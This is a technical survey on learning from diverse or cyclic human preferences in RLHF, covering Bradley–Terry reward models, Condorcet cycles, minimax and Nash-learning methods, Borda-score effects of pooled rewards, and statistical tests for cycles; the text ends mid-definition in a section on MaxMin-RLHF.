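# Learning from diverse or cyclic human preferences in RLHF: minimax and multi-party methods and their guarantees

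## Pairwise comparisons, reward models and the two ways they fail

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system, usually a large language model, on people's judgements about which of two outputs is better. Developers use it when nobody can write the goal as a formula but people can recognise a better answer. The standard method fits one scoring function to the choices of all the annotators, the people who compare the outputs. This is reasonable if the annotators want roughly the same thing, but otherwise the function may not match anyone's view. There are also sets of choices that no scoring function can represent.

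### The training pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the three-step version of RLHF that became standard. The team used it to turn OpenAI's language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

RLHF begins with supervised fine-tuning. Annotators write good answers to a set of prompts (about 13,000 for InstructGPT), and developers train the model to imitate them. The result is the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Like any language model, it is a policy $\pi$, meaning a rule that assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$ to each prompt $x$.

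Reward modelling comes next. The model produces several responses to the same prompt, annotators mark which they prefer, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each response a score $r(x,y)$. The Bradley–Terry model connects scores to choices. It sets the chance that an annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$ at

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)} + e^{r(x,y')}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

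Equal scores give each response an even chance of being preferred, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scored response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula by assuming that an annotator sees each response's true reward plus a random error and picks the response with the larger total. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a bell-like curve, the formula follows exactly. This derivation attributes disagreement between annotators to different random errors around a reward they share, and that assumption causes most of the problems with diverse preferences.

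To fit the scores, developers take $n$ comparisons, each with a preferred response $y^w_i$ and a rejected one $y^l_i$, and minimise the negative log-likelihood

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y^w_i) - r(x_i, y^l_i)\big).$$

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that if the reward is a weighted sum of features, fitting the reward model is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. They also note that comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Adding 5 to every score, for example, does not change the loss. This is harmless with a single reward function, but it makes it difficult to tell whether one group of annotators is better off than another.

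The last step is policy optimisation. Developers train the language model by reinforcement learning to produce responses that score well, subject to a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under $\pi$ of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they move apart, and $\beta$ sets its weight. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already uses this KL penalty to keep the trained policy from moving too far from the original model. The reward model is only an estimate, and without the penalty a policy tends to find outputs that score well because the estimate is wrong.

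The objective has an exact solution, $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. If the reference model produces two responses equally often and annotators split 60 to 40 between them, the trained policy reproduces that split at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the odds rise from 1.5 to $1.5^{10}$, so the policy produces the favoured response about 58 times as often as the other. A modest majority in the data can therefore become near-unanimity in the output, even with no fitting error.

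Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors as labellers and wrote that their procedure aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly these labellers and the researchers themselves. Labellers who had contributed no training data liked the results about as much. The team still considered it an open question how such models perform with broader groups of users, or on inputs where people disagree.

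### What a single score rules out

A reward model scores each response with a single number. Of any two responses, one scores higher or they tie (completeness), and if A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C (transitivity). Anyone who trains a reward model therefore assumes that the preferences behind the data form one ranking from best to worst, as Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) stress in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

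The Bradley–Terry model is stricter still, because under it the odds multiply. If annotators prefer A to B by three to one and B to C by three to one, they must prefer A to C by nine to one, or 90% of the time. If they actually prefer A to C only 60% of the time, the majorities still rank A first, B second and C third, but no set of scores reproduces all three preference rates.

### Groups that disagree and majorities that run in a circle

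One failure arises when annotators fall into groups with different preferences. A group here is a set of annotators treated as sharing the same preferences; some papers call it a "party" or "sub-population". A pooled reward model, which is fitted to everyone's comparisons and ignores which group each annotator belongs to, averages over the groups, and the policy trained on it may suit one of them badly.

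The other failure occurs when majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle. For example, most annotators might prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. No reward function can match these preferences, because it would need $r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)$. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that if there is no such cycle, some reward function ranks responses as the majorities do.

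The two failures are easy to confuse because both are described as "diverse preferences". An example from Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, shows the first failure without the second. Half the population gives responses A, B and C rewards of 1, ½ and 0, and the other half gives them 0, ½ and 1. Pooling the comparisons gives a 50–50 split on every pair, so there is no cycle. A reward function that scores all three responses equally fits the pooled data perfectly, so a check on the fit would find nothing wrong. But pooling loses the important fact that B is a compromise worth ½ to everyone, while A and C each leave half the population with nothing. Sampling noise may then tip the fitted model towards A or C.

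(Zhong and colleagues say that a method which keeps the groups apart would choose B. That is right if the policy must settle on one response. A policy that tosses a coin between A and C also gives each group ½ on average, so rules that look only at expected reward cannot separate the coin from the compromise.)

For cycles, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give three people who score three responses as follows.

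| Response | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 7 |

Each column is a consistent ranking: C, A, B for the first person; B, C, A for the second; and A, B, C for the third. But the majority preferences, each two to one, form a cycle. Persons 1 and 3 prefer A to B, persons 2 and 3 prefer B to C, and persons 1 and 2 prefer C to A. Psychologists have long argued over whether individuals have cyclic preferences, but a developer can encounter a cycle either way, because pooling consistent rankings can create one.

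If every annotator has a consistent ranking, their combined preferences can form a cycle only when annotators disagree, but disagreement often produces no cycle.

### Preferences as a zero-sum game

If no reward function fits, one can work with the comparisons directly. For a fixed prompt, define the preference margin

$$M(y,y') = 2P(y \succ y') - 1,$$

which runs from $-1$ (everyone prefers $y'$) through 0 (a tie) to 1 (everyone prefers $y$). Written out for all pairs, the margins form a matrix. It is antisymmetric, $M(y,y') = -M(y',y)$, because whatever $y$ wins by, $y'$ loses by, and its diagonal is zero. The three people in the table give

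$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac13 & -\tfrac13 \\ -\tfrac13 & 0 & \tfrac13 \\ \tfrac13 & -\tfrac13 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which is rock, paper, scissors at a third of the usual stakes. The two opposed groups give a matrix of zeros. Some papers, *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) among them, keep the raw probabilities, so that the entries for a pair add up to one instead of cancelling. The change of scale makes no difference to the best strategies.

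Now let two players each choose a response without seeing the other's choice, and let the second pay the first the margin. This is a two-player zero-sum game: one side's gain is the other's loss. The players may randomise, and if the first draws from a distribution $p$ and the second from $q$, the average payment is $p^{\top} M q$. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 says that

$$\max_{p} \min_{q}\; p^{\top} M q \;=\; \min_{q} \max_{p}\; p^{\top} M q.$$

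In words, it costs nothing to announce your distribution first, provided you chose it well.

Because $M$ is antisymmetric, $p^{\top} M p = 0$ for every $p$, so either player can break even by copying the opponent's distribution. The left side is therefore at most zero and the right side is at least zero. The two sides are equal, so both are zero, and some $p$ has $p^{\top} M q \ge 0$ for every $q$. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) uses such a distribution as its solution concept. It is known as a minimax winner and is the usual solution when preferences are cyclic. In the three-person example, it chooses A, B and C with probability 1/3 each.

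The minimax method may not help when groups disagree without creating a cycle. If the pooled margins are all zero, every distribution ties with every other, so every policy qualifies as a solution, including those that always leave half the population with nothing. The game uses only the pooled margins, and pooling removes the information about how the groups differ.

A language model has too many possible responses for anyone to write out the matrix, so the algorithms approach the solution by repeated play. Most use no-regret learning. Regret is the difference between an algorithm's total loss over $T$ rounds and the total loss of the best single fixed choice in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm's regret per round shrinks to zero whatever losses it faces; ordinary gradient descent has this property in suitable settings. If two such algorithms play each other and each ends with regret of at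 most $\varepsilon$ per round, neither could have gained more than $\varepsilon$ by any fixed change against the other's average play, so the two averages lie within $2\varepsilon$ of a solution. This guarantee covers only the averages, and the strategies of individual rounds may keep cycling. Swamy and colleagues proved that one copy playing against itself is enough, since antisymmetry gives both players the same problem.

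### Three meanings of "minimax" and two of "Nash"

Papers on this subject use "minimax" or "max-min" in three ways. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) seeks the policy that does best for the worst-off group. It maximises $\min_g F_g(\pi)$, where $F_g$ is group $g$'s expected reward minus the KL penalty. Munos and colleagues, and Swamy and colleagues, take the minimum over competing policies instead. They maximise $\min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$, the chance of being preferred to the strongest rival. In statistics, a minimax lower bound is a theorem that no learning method, given $n$ comparisons, can keep its error below a certain level on every population the assumptions allow. It measures how hard the problem is and is not an objective for training a policy.

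A policy can be ideal by one of the first two standards and poor by the other. Suppose 90% of annotators give response A a reward of 1 and response B a reward of 0.9, while the other 10% give A 0 and B 1. Suppose also that everyone always picks the response they value more and that there is no KL penalty. A wins 90% of comparisons, so the policy that no other policy can beat always answers A. The policy that does best for the worst-off group answers B 10/11 of the time, which gives both groups an expected reward of 10/11.

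"Nash" also has two meanings here. Maximizing Nash welfare means maximizing the geometric mean of the groups' expected rewards. This mean is zero if any group's expected reward is zero, so it protects minorities more than an ordinary average does. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only its own strategy. In Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), the method of Munos and colleagues, the players are two policies competing to be preferred, not the groups of annotators, and the method has no term for any group's welfare. In the example just given, Nash welfare always selects B, while the equilibrium always selects A.

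### Where the ideas come from

The oldest strand of this work is social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. The Marquis de Condorcet described majority cycles in 1785. Swamy and colleagues trace the minimax winner to work by Kreweras in 1965 and Fishburn in 1984.

Computer scientists encountered cyclic preferences through the dueling bandits problem, which Yue and colleagues introduced in 2009. A learner repeatedly picks two options, such as two rankings of search results, and sees only which one wins. Most early work assumed that one option, called a Condorcet winner, beats every other. Dudík and colleagues dropped this assumption in 2015 and proposed the randomised winner instead, noting that a population's preferences can be intransitive even when each user's are transitive.

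RLHF in its present form dates from *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). That method already relied on a Bradley–Terry reward, according to *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for such algorithms. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Wang and colleagues with the first study that year of a von Neumann winner as the goal of learning. Munos and colleagues followed in December, and Swamy and colleagues in January 2024. Chakraborty and colleagues focused on the worst-off group in February. Zhong and colleagues circulated the first version of their paper in March. The rewritten version treats both failures, with separately learned group rewards where rewards exist and a von Neumann winner where preferences may be cyclic.

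## Checking whether any reward function fits

A reward function can rank the responses as the majorities do exactly when the pairwise comparisons contain no Condorcet cycle. A much stricter test is whether the Bradley–Terry model reproduces the actual percentages. It is hard to establish from data that a cycle is real, because a few close votes can produce one by chance.

### Building a cycle from consistent rankings

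The three people in the earlier table rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, as in Condorcet's classic example. Each ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

The groups holding these rankings can differ in size. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) assigns the three rankings to shares $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$ of a population. Only the second group prefers B to A, so A beats B with $1-\alpha_2$ of the votes. Likewise, B beats C with $1-\alpha_3$ and C beats A with $1-\alpha_1$. A cycle occurs whenever every share is below one half. For example, shares of 45%, 45% and 10% give majorities of 55%, 90% and 55%.

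A real population will also contain people with the other three possible rankings. Liu and colleagues sampled mixes of all six rankings at random and found that about 6% produced a cycle. That figure treats every possible mix as equally likely, so it doesn't estimate how likely a cycle is in any actual population.

Some kinds of disagreement cannot produce a cycle. Suppose annotators differ only over how long an answer should be, and each likes an answer less the further it is from their favourite length. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) uses the classical result that majority votes over single-peaked preferences are transitive. With a short, a medium and a long answer, nobody ranks the medium one last. In Condorcet's example, every response is somebody's last choice, so none can be the middle option. A cycle therefore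 requires people to weigh at least two considerations differently, such as length and accuracy.

### The cycle theorem

In their paper accepted by the *Annals of Statistics*, Liu and colleagues say that a reward function captures a population's preferences if $r(y) > r(y')$ whenever more than half the population prefers $y$ to $y'$. They prove that if no pair is exactly tied, such a function exists if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle.

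One direction is the argument already given, that no set of scores can fall all the way round a circle.

The proof of the other direction constructs the reward function. It starts a line with any one response and adds the others one at a time, placing each just ahead of the first response in the line that it beats, or at the end if it beats none. Everything ahead of the added response then beats it, so each response in the finished line beats the one directly behind it. If a response also beat one further ahead, the two of them and the responses between them would form a cycle. When there are no cycles, each response therefore beats everything behind it, and any scores that decrease along the line give a reward function that fits the preferences.

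A developer can detect cycles of any length by checking only groups of three responses, because any cycle contains a cycle of three. Take the shortest cycle among its responses, and suppose it has four or more. If the last response beat the second, dropping the first would leave a shorter cycle, which is impossible. So the second beats the last, but then the first, second and last form a cycle of three, which is also shorter. Ten responses to a prompt give only 120 triples to check.

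This shortcut works only if every pair has a strict majority. Suppose four annotators rank four responses ABCD, DABC, CDAB and BCDA. A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each by three to one. A ties with C and B ties with D, so there is a cycle of four but no cycle of three. Missing comparisons can also hide a cycle. In Pásztor and colleagues' Condorcet example, a dataset with only A–B and B–C comparisons yields a reward that puts A first, with no sign of a conflict. If the A–B comparisons are missing instead, B comes first.

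The theorem also concerns only the direction of each majority, not its size. In another example from Liu and colleagues, two annotators rank the responses A, B, C and three rank them C, A, B. C beats both rivals by three to two, and everyone prefers A to B. There is no cycle, and a reward function that ranks C, A, B matches every majority. But a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison ranks A first, because A wins seven of its ten comparisons and C wins six. A developer who finds no cycles in this data could therefore still train a policy towards A, even though most annotators prefer C.

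### How likely a cycle is in theory

Liu and colleagues also calculate how often to expect a cycle. They assume that each of $m$ annotators independently draws a ranking of $n$ responses from the Luce model, which gives response $y_i$ a positive weight $\lambda_i$. The annotator picks a favourite with probability proportional to weight, removes it, and picks again from the rest until none are left. If $m \ge 3$ and all weights lie between fixed positive limits $A$ and $B$, then

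$$\Pr(\text{cycle}) \;\ge\; 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants that depend on $m$, $A$ and $B$.

For most panel sizes, the proof divides the responses into separate triples, whose rankings are independent under the Luce model. With four annotators, it uses groups of four responses because four annotators cannot produce a cycle of three. If each triple forms a cycle with probability at least $c$, the probability that none does is at most $(1-c)^{\lfloor n/3 \rfloor}$. With three annotators and equal weights, $c = 1/18$, because 12 of the 216 equally likely combinations of rankings are cyclic. The lower bound on the probability of a cycle then passes 50% at 39 responses and 90% at 123. With four responses to a prompt, the probability is between 5.6% and 22%.

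Unequal weights weaken the guarantee quickly. Outside the four-annotator case, the proof uses $c = (A^2/6B^2)^m$. If the largest weight is twice the smallest, the bound reaches 50% only at about 29,000 responses for three annotators and about 17 million for five. The true probabilities are probably much higher, since the proof counts only one of the many ways a panel's preferences can form a cycle. Still, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that labelers typically rank only a few responses, and the theorem guarantees very little for so few.

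A more serious limitation is that, under the Luce model, a reward function fits the underlying population perfectly. A randomly drawn annotator prefers $y_i$ to $y_j$ with probability $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)$, which is the Bradley–Terry formula with reward $\log \lambda_i$. The cycles appear because a small panel is a noisy sample of that population, and adding responses creates more close pairs that noise can reverse. For example, if A, B and C have weights of 4, 2 and 1, then in the population A beats B and B beats C by two to one, and A beats C by four to one. A panel of three still produces a cycle about 2.5% of the time, but this rate approaches zero as annotators are added.

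How much this matters depends on whom the panel represents. If the three members are a committee and only their preferences count, the cycle is real. If they are a sample of users, the cycle may be sampling error, and the remedy is to ask more users.

The independence assumption is also doubtful, because annotators who like brevity in one answer tend to like it in others. Such correlations prevent cycles if everyone disagrees along a single dimension, but three balanced factions like Condorcet's produce a cycle that persists however many annotators join. Lasting factions are the main reason to worry about cycles in a large population, and this version of the Luce model leaves them out. The assumption of bounded weights rules out another common case, in which some responses are so bad that almost nobody would choose them.

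### Measured intransitivity

The evidence comes from three kinds of cycle: within one person's choices, in a population's pooled choices, and across evaluation criteria. We can infer little about the other kinds from a high rate of one.

Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) is the classic study of cyclic preferences in individuals. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites it to support the claim that human preferences are often cyclic. Tversky used five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of \$5.00 to an 11/24 chance of \$4.00, with slightly better odds at each small drop in the prize. He picked eight of eighteen students because a preliminary session suggested they might be intransitive, and he showed them each pair of gambles 20 times. Several tended to choose the bigger prize when the gambles were close together and the better odds when they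 were far apart, so their preferences formed a cycle.

Later work disagrees about how much of this is noise. Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed Tversky's data in 1985 and found that only one student's violations were statistically significant. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues (2022) used response times as well as choices and concluded that a substantial share of the violations in two datasets were genuine. These studies don't measure how often violations occur when people compare long pieces of text. Many RLHF datasets can't be used to estimate that rate either, because annotators judge each pair only once, which gives no repeat measurements, or rank a whole list, which cannot produce a cycle.

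For pooled populations, Liu and colleagues cite a majority cycle that Kurrild-Klitgaard reported in 2001 from a large electorate. This single example shows that such cycles occur among real voters, but not how common they are.

More figures are available for language models acting as judges, whose judgements developers also use as training data. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences over long answers to questions, reports cycles in 4.7% of the triples tested for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These rates exclude triples in which one answer's two wins have already ruled out a cycle, so they would be lower as a share of all triples. They also do not distinguish stable cyclic preferences from inconsistent judgements between close answers.

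In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tried to make that separation. They asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, people in self-driving-car dilemmas (the Moral Machine), city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. Each task had 50 items and therefore 1,225 pairs. They repeated every comparison with four prompt wordings and in both orders, and gave the items random labels.

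Chawla and colleagues test for strong stochastic transitivity. If A is usually chosen over B, and B over C, then A must be chosen over C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. Any model that adds independent, identically distributed noise to one fixed score per item satisfies this condition. They compared the average violation with simulated data from a single noisy ranking and rejected the single ranking in nearly all cases. The violations remained when they held the wording and order fixed. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but would strongly prefer to sacrifice the old woman before the athlete.

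That example is a cycle, but the test counts violations of strong stochastic transitivity, which can occur without one, as in the earlier example with preference rates of 75%, 75% and 60%. The team attributes the violations to each model mixing several consistent rankings. This is plausible for moral dilemmas, and the human answers to the Moral Machine also required more than one ranking (an effective number of 2.57, where 1 would mean that a single ranking carried all the weight). But OLMo 3 7B requires an effective 4.86 rankings for city populations, which have one correct order. Patchy knowledge seems a likelier cause there than plural values.

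Cycles can also arise across criteria. Gordienko and colleagues treated metrics as voters and language models as candidates in HELM's results for MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects. In formal logic, the models ranked, from best to worst, GPT-4, Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5 on accuracy; Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 on speed; and GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Qwen1.5 on brevity. These rankings form a Condorcet cycle, in which each model loses to another on two of the three metrics.

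The team found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. The high count is less surprising given that 23 models give 1,771 triples to search in each subject. In 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and metrics, the rankings were single-peaked in every subject and so could not produce a cycle. Developers who rate responses on several criteria and take a majority across them can therefore end up with cyclic preferences, but the study involved no annotators and doesn't show how often people's preferences are cyclic.

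None of these figures measures how often majority preferences form cycles among the human annotators of an RLHF dataset. A dataset with two responses per prompt cannot be used to measure this, because a cycle needs at least three responses. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a data pipeline that looks for cycles and near ties and corrects or down-weights them. Its labels agreed with human checks 93% of the time on objective questions and 84% on subjective ones, against 81% and 76% for human annotation alone. Such a pipeline removes mistakes, but it could also remove cycles that come from real differences between groups of people.

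### Testing a dataset for cycles

Since the published figures do not transfer, a developer has to measure. A workable procedure, run on the raw labels, is as follows.

1. Take a sample of prompts with at least three responses each, and collect judgements on every pair. Draw the annotators at random from the population of interest and randomise the order of the two responses.
2. Repeat each comparison with many annotators and record who made each judgement. Ask some of them to judge all three pairs, more than once.
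3. Estimate the preference margin for each pair and note which triples form a cycle.
4. Compare those cycles with what sampling noise alone would produce.

The last step matters because noise produces many cycles. Suppose three responses are equally good and separate annotators judge each pair. Ignoring ties, either response in a pair is equally likely to win the majority. Two of the eight equally likely outcomes are cycles, so a quarter of such triples will look cyclic.

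Suppose 100 annotators judge each pair in one triple, using different people for each pair, with these results.

| Pair | Votes | Margin | Chance of a majority at least this large if the true split is even |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 58–42 | 0.16 | 6.7% |
| B over C | 61–39 | 0.22 | 1.8% |
| C over A | 57–43 | 0.14 | 9.7% |

The votes form a cycle, but a cycle requires all three majorities, so the evidence for it is only as strong as the evidence for the weakest majority. Here that is C over A, whose p-value of 9.7% misses the usual 5% threshold. If the population were evenly split between C and A, and the other two percentages were as estimated, there would be no true cycle, but samples of this size would still show one about 42% of the time.

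The same votes are much stronger evidence against Bradley–Terry. Huang and colleagues use a theorem by which the log-odds of any set of preferences split into differences between scores and a cyclic remainder. For a triple, the remainder is the average of the log-odds taken round the circle:

$$c = \tfrac13\left(\ln\tfrac{58}{42} + \ln\tfrac{61}{39} + \ln\tfrac{57}{43}\right) \approx 0.35.$$

Under Bradley–Terry, the true value would be zero. The standard error is about 0.12, so the estimate is three standard errors from zero, a gap that would arise by chance about 0.3% of the time. These 300 judgements are enough for the developer to reject Bradley–Terry, but not yet to claim a cycle. If 400 annotators per pair gave the same percentages, the p-value for the weakest majority would fall from 9.7% to about 0.3%, and the cycle would be well established. If the true split is 57 to 43, a developer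 needs roughly 310 judgements on that pair for an 80% chance of confirming the majority.

With many prompts, some triples will pass even a strict test for cycles by chance. One can simulate data from a fitted model that has no cycles, as Chawla and colleagues do with a single noisy ranking, and count the cycles that appear. But preferences estimated from small samples look more lopsided than they are, so a simple simulation can understate how many cycles noise produces.

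An analyst can avoid this problem by finding the cyclic triples in half of the judgements and counting how many form the same cycle in the other half. If a triple has no true cycle, at least one of the three majorities behind the apparent cycle is reversed or tied in the population, so the cycle will reappear in the second half at most half the time. With 200 cyclic triples from separate prompts in the first half, no more than about 100 should reappear if none are real. Finding 130 would be strong evidence that some are real.

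The annotators who judged all three pairs can then help locate the source of the cycle. If nearly all of them are individually consistent, the cycle comes from pooling their judgments, and a separate reward function for each group may fit even though a single one cannot. If individual annotators repeatedly produce the cycle, dividing them into groups will not remove it.

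## What one reward model learns from groups that disagree

Even without a cycle, a reward model trained on pooled comparisons can score one response above another that has a higher average reward. This can happen with just two responses and a model that fits the pooled comparisons exactly.

### An average of preferences, not of rewards

Suppose group $g$ supplies a share $\eta_g$ of the comparisons and prefers A to B with probability $P_g$. In the pooled data, A then wins with probability $\bar P = \sum_g \eta_g P_g$. If $d = r(A) - r(B)$ is the gap between the fitted scores, the expected loss on this pair is

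$$-\bar P \log \sigma(d) - (1-\bar P)\log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big),$$

and its derivative is $\sigma(d) - \bar P$. The loss is smallest where $\sigma(d) = \bar P$, so maximum likelihood fits the size-weighted average of the groups' preference probabilities. "Size" here means a group's share of the comparisons. A group that labels twice as much counts twice.

Averaging probabilities can give the opposite answer to averaging rewards. Let 60% of annotators hold rewards of 3 for A and 0 for B, while the other 40% hold 0 for A and 10 for B. If both groups follow the Bradley–Terry model, then

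$$\bar P = 0.6\,\sigma(3) + 0.4\,\sigma(-10) \approx 0.6 \times 0.953 + 0.4 \times 0.00005 \approx 0.57.$$

The pooled model scores A about 0.29 above B, even though the average reward is 1.8 for A and 4.0 for B. If the reference model produces both responses equally often and the KL penalty has weight $\beta = 0.1$, the trained policy produces A about 18 times as often as B.

The reversal happens because the logistic function flattens out. Raising the smaller group's reward for B from 10 to 1,000 changes almost nothing, since that group already picks B nearly every time. But if the larger group's reward for A were below about 1.6, that group would pick A less than five times in six, and the pooled model would favour B.

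More data of the same kind would not help, because a population of identical people who all value A at 0.29 more than B would produce the same 57%. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that no algorithm can always recover the order of average rewards from anonymous comparisons. Their proof uses two populations. In the first, half the people value B at 3 more than A and the rest value it at 1 less. In the second, half value B at 1 more than A and the rest value it at 3 less. If people always choose what they value more, both populations split 50–50, although B has the higher average in the first and A in the second.

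Bradley–Terry rewards measure how consistently people choose. A gap of 10 means that a group almost never picks A, perhaps because its members care a great deal or because the difference is small but obvious. The average reward therefore shows that B is better for people on average only if a unit of reward means the same thing in both groups.

### The link to the Borda score

With three or more responses, a single reward function usually cannot match the groups' average preference for every pair. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that a mixture of Bradley–Terry groups need not follow the Bradley–Terry model. For example, suppose half the annotators give A, B and C rewards of 3, 0 and 0, and the other half give them 3, 3 and 0. Across all annotators, A beats B 73% of the time, and B beats C 73% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry,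 A would then beat C 88% of the time, but the actual rate is 95%.

What the fitted model does get right is each response's average win rate. Suppose developers draw both responses in a pair independently from a distribution $q$. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero for each score gives

$$\sum_{y'} q(y')\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big) = \sum_{y'} q(y')\,P(y \succ y').$$

The right side is the Borda score of $y$, the chance that a random annotator prefers $y$ to a randomly drawn rival. The left side is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every response, so one response has a higher fitted reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo, a mathematician who worked long before RLHF.

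Siththaranjan and colleagues apply the result to hidden context, their term for anything that affects a comparison but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, mood or instructions. They imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well-off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention it less. Students who need the grant lose a lot as a result, while the majority gains only slightly.

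If annotators always choose the response they value more, a response's Borda score depends only on its place in each person's ranking. The same paper gives an example.

| Response | Reward for 60% | Reward for 30% | Reward for 10% | Average reward | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

A has the highest average reward and beats each rival 60–40, so it is the Condorcet winner. The pooled model still ranks B first because B beats C 90–10.

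The fitted order does match the order of average rewards if each annotator's departures from the average are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for every response, with some unusual distributions excluded. Random error might meet this condition, but differences between groups with settled tastes generally don't. In the table, for example, opinion on A varies greatly, while everyone agrees on C.

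Whether the Borda ranking is bad depends on what the developer wants. Halpern and colleagues note that it favours responses most people find acceptable over those that divide them, and that critics think this rewards blandness. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which three groups of equal size judge summaries. One group gives long summaries a reward of 4, another gives short ones 4, and both give medium ones 1. The third group gives medium summaries 1 and the others 0. The pooled model ranks medium summaries first, although their average reward is 1 and the average for both long and short ones is 1.33. Siththaranjan and colleagues, however, warn that a rule that gives full weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous. Either position is defensible, but a developer who fits a pooled model adopts the Borda rule without choosing it.

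### How the choice of pairs changes the reward

The Borda score depends on $q$, the distribution developers sample responses from. Changing $q$ can therefore change the fitted ranking even if nobody's preferences change and the data are unlimited.

In the table above, A's Borda score minus B's is $0.1 - 0.4\,q(C)$. The reward model ranks A first if C makes up less than a quarter of the sampled responses, and B first if it makes up more. Adding one paraphrase of A and one of B to a uniform sample would cut C's share from a third to a fifth and move A into first place. Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, so the ranking can depend on how often each answer is repeated in the sample.

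Shirali and colleagues construct a more sensitive case, in which raising a third response's share from 2% to 4% swaps the top two responses. This small change is enough because the top two are almost exactly tied head to head. They analysed direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, but the same argument applies to RLHF.

They also used answers from 5,101 people whom the Pew Research Center asked how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. They estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else, then computed Borda scores for the four possible answers. With uniform sampling, the third answer had the highest Borda score, although the fourth had the highest average reward. A moderate change in the sampling distribution (0.2 in total variation distance) changed which answer ranked first. These are real opinions,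 but the respondents were not comparing pairs of AI outputs and the team selected the question, so we cannot infer from this result how often such reversals happen in RLHF.

The ranking theorem also requires that developers draw the two responses independently. If some responses are compared mostly with weak ones, the fitted rewards may rank responses differently than the Borda scores do. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) find in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that RLHF's worst-case loss of average utility is unbounded when the draws are correlated.

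Many developers also replace several annotators' labels with the majority's choice before fitting the model, which changes the voting rule. According to Halpern and colleagues, the fitted model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. That rule would put A first in the table. In the two-response example, majority labels would make a 57% preference for A look unanimous.

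### The MaxMin-RLHF impossibility theorem

Chakraborty and colleagues try to put a lower bound on how badly a pooled model serves a particular group. They define the diversity of two groups as the total variation distance between their preference distributions,

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_i,P_j) = \tfrac12 \sum_z |P_i(z) - P_j(z)|,$$

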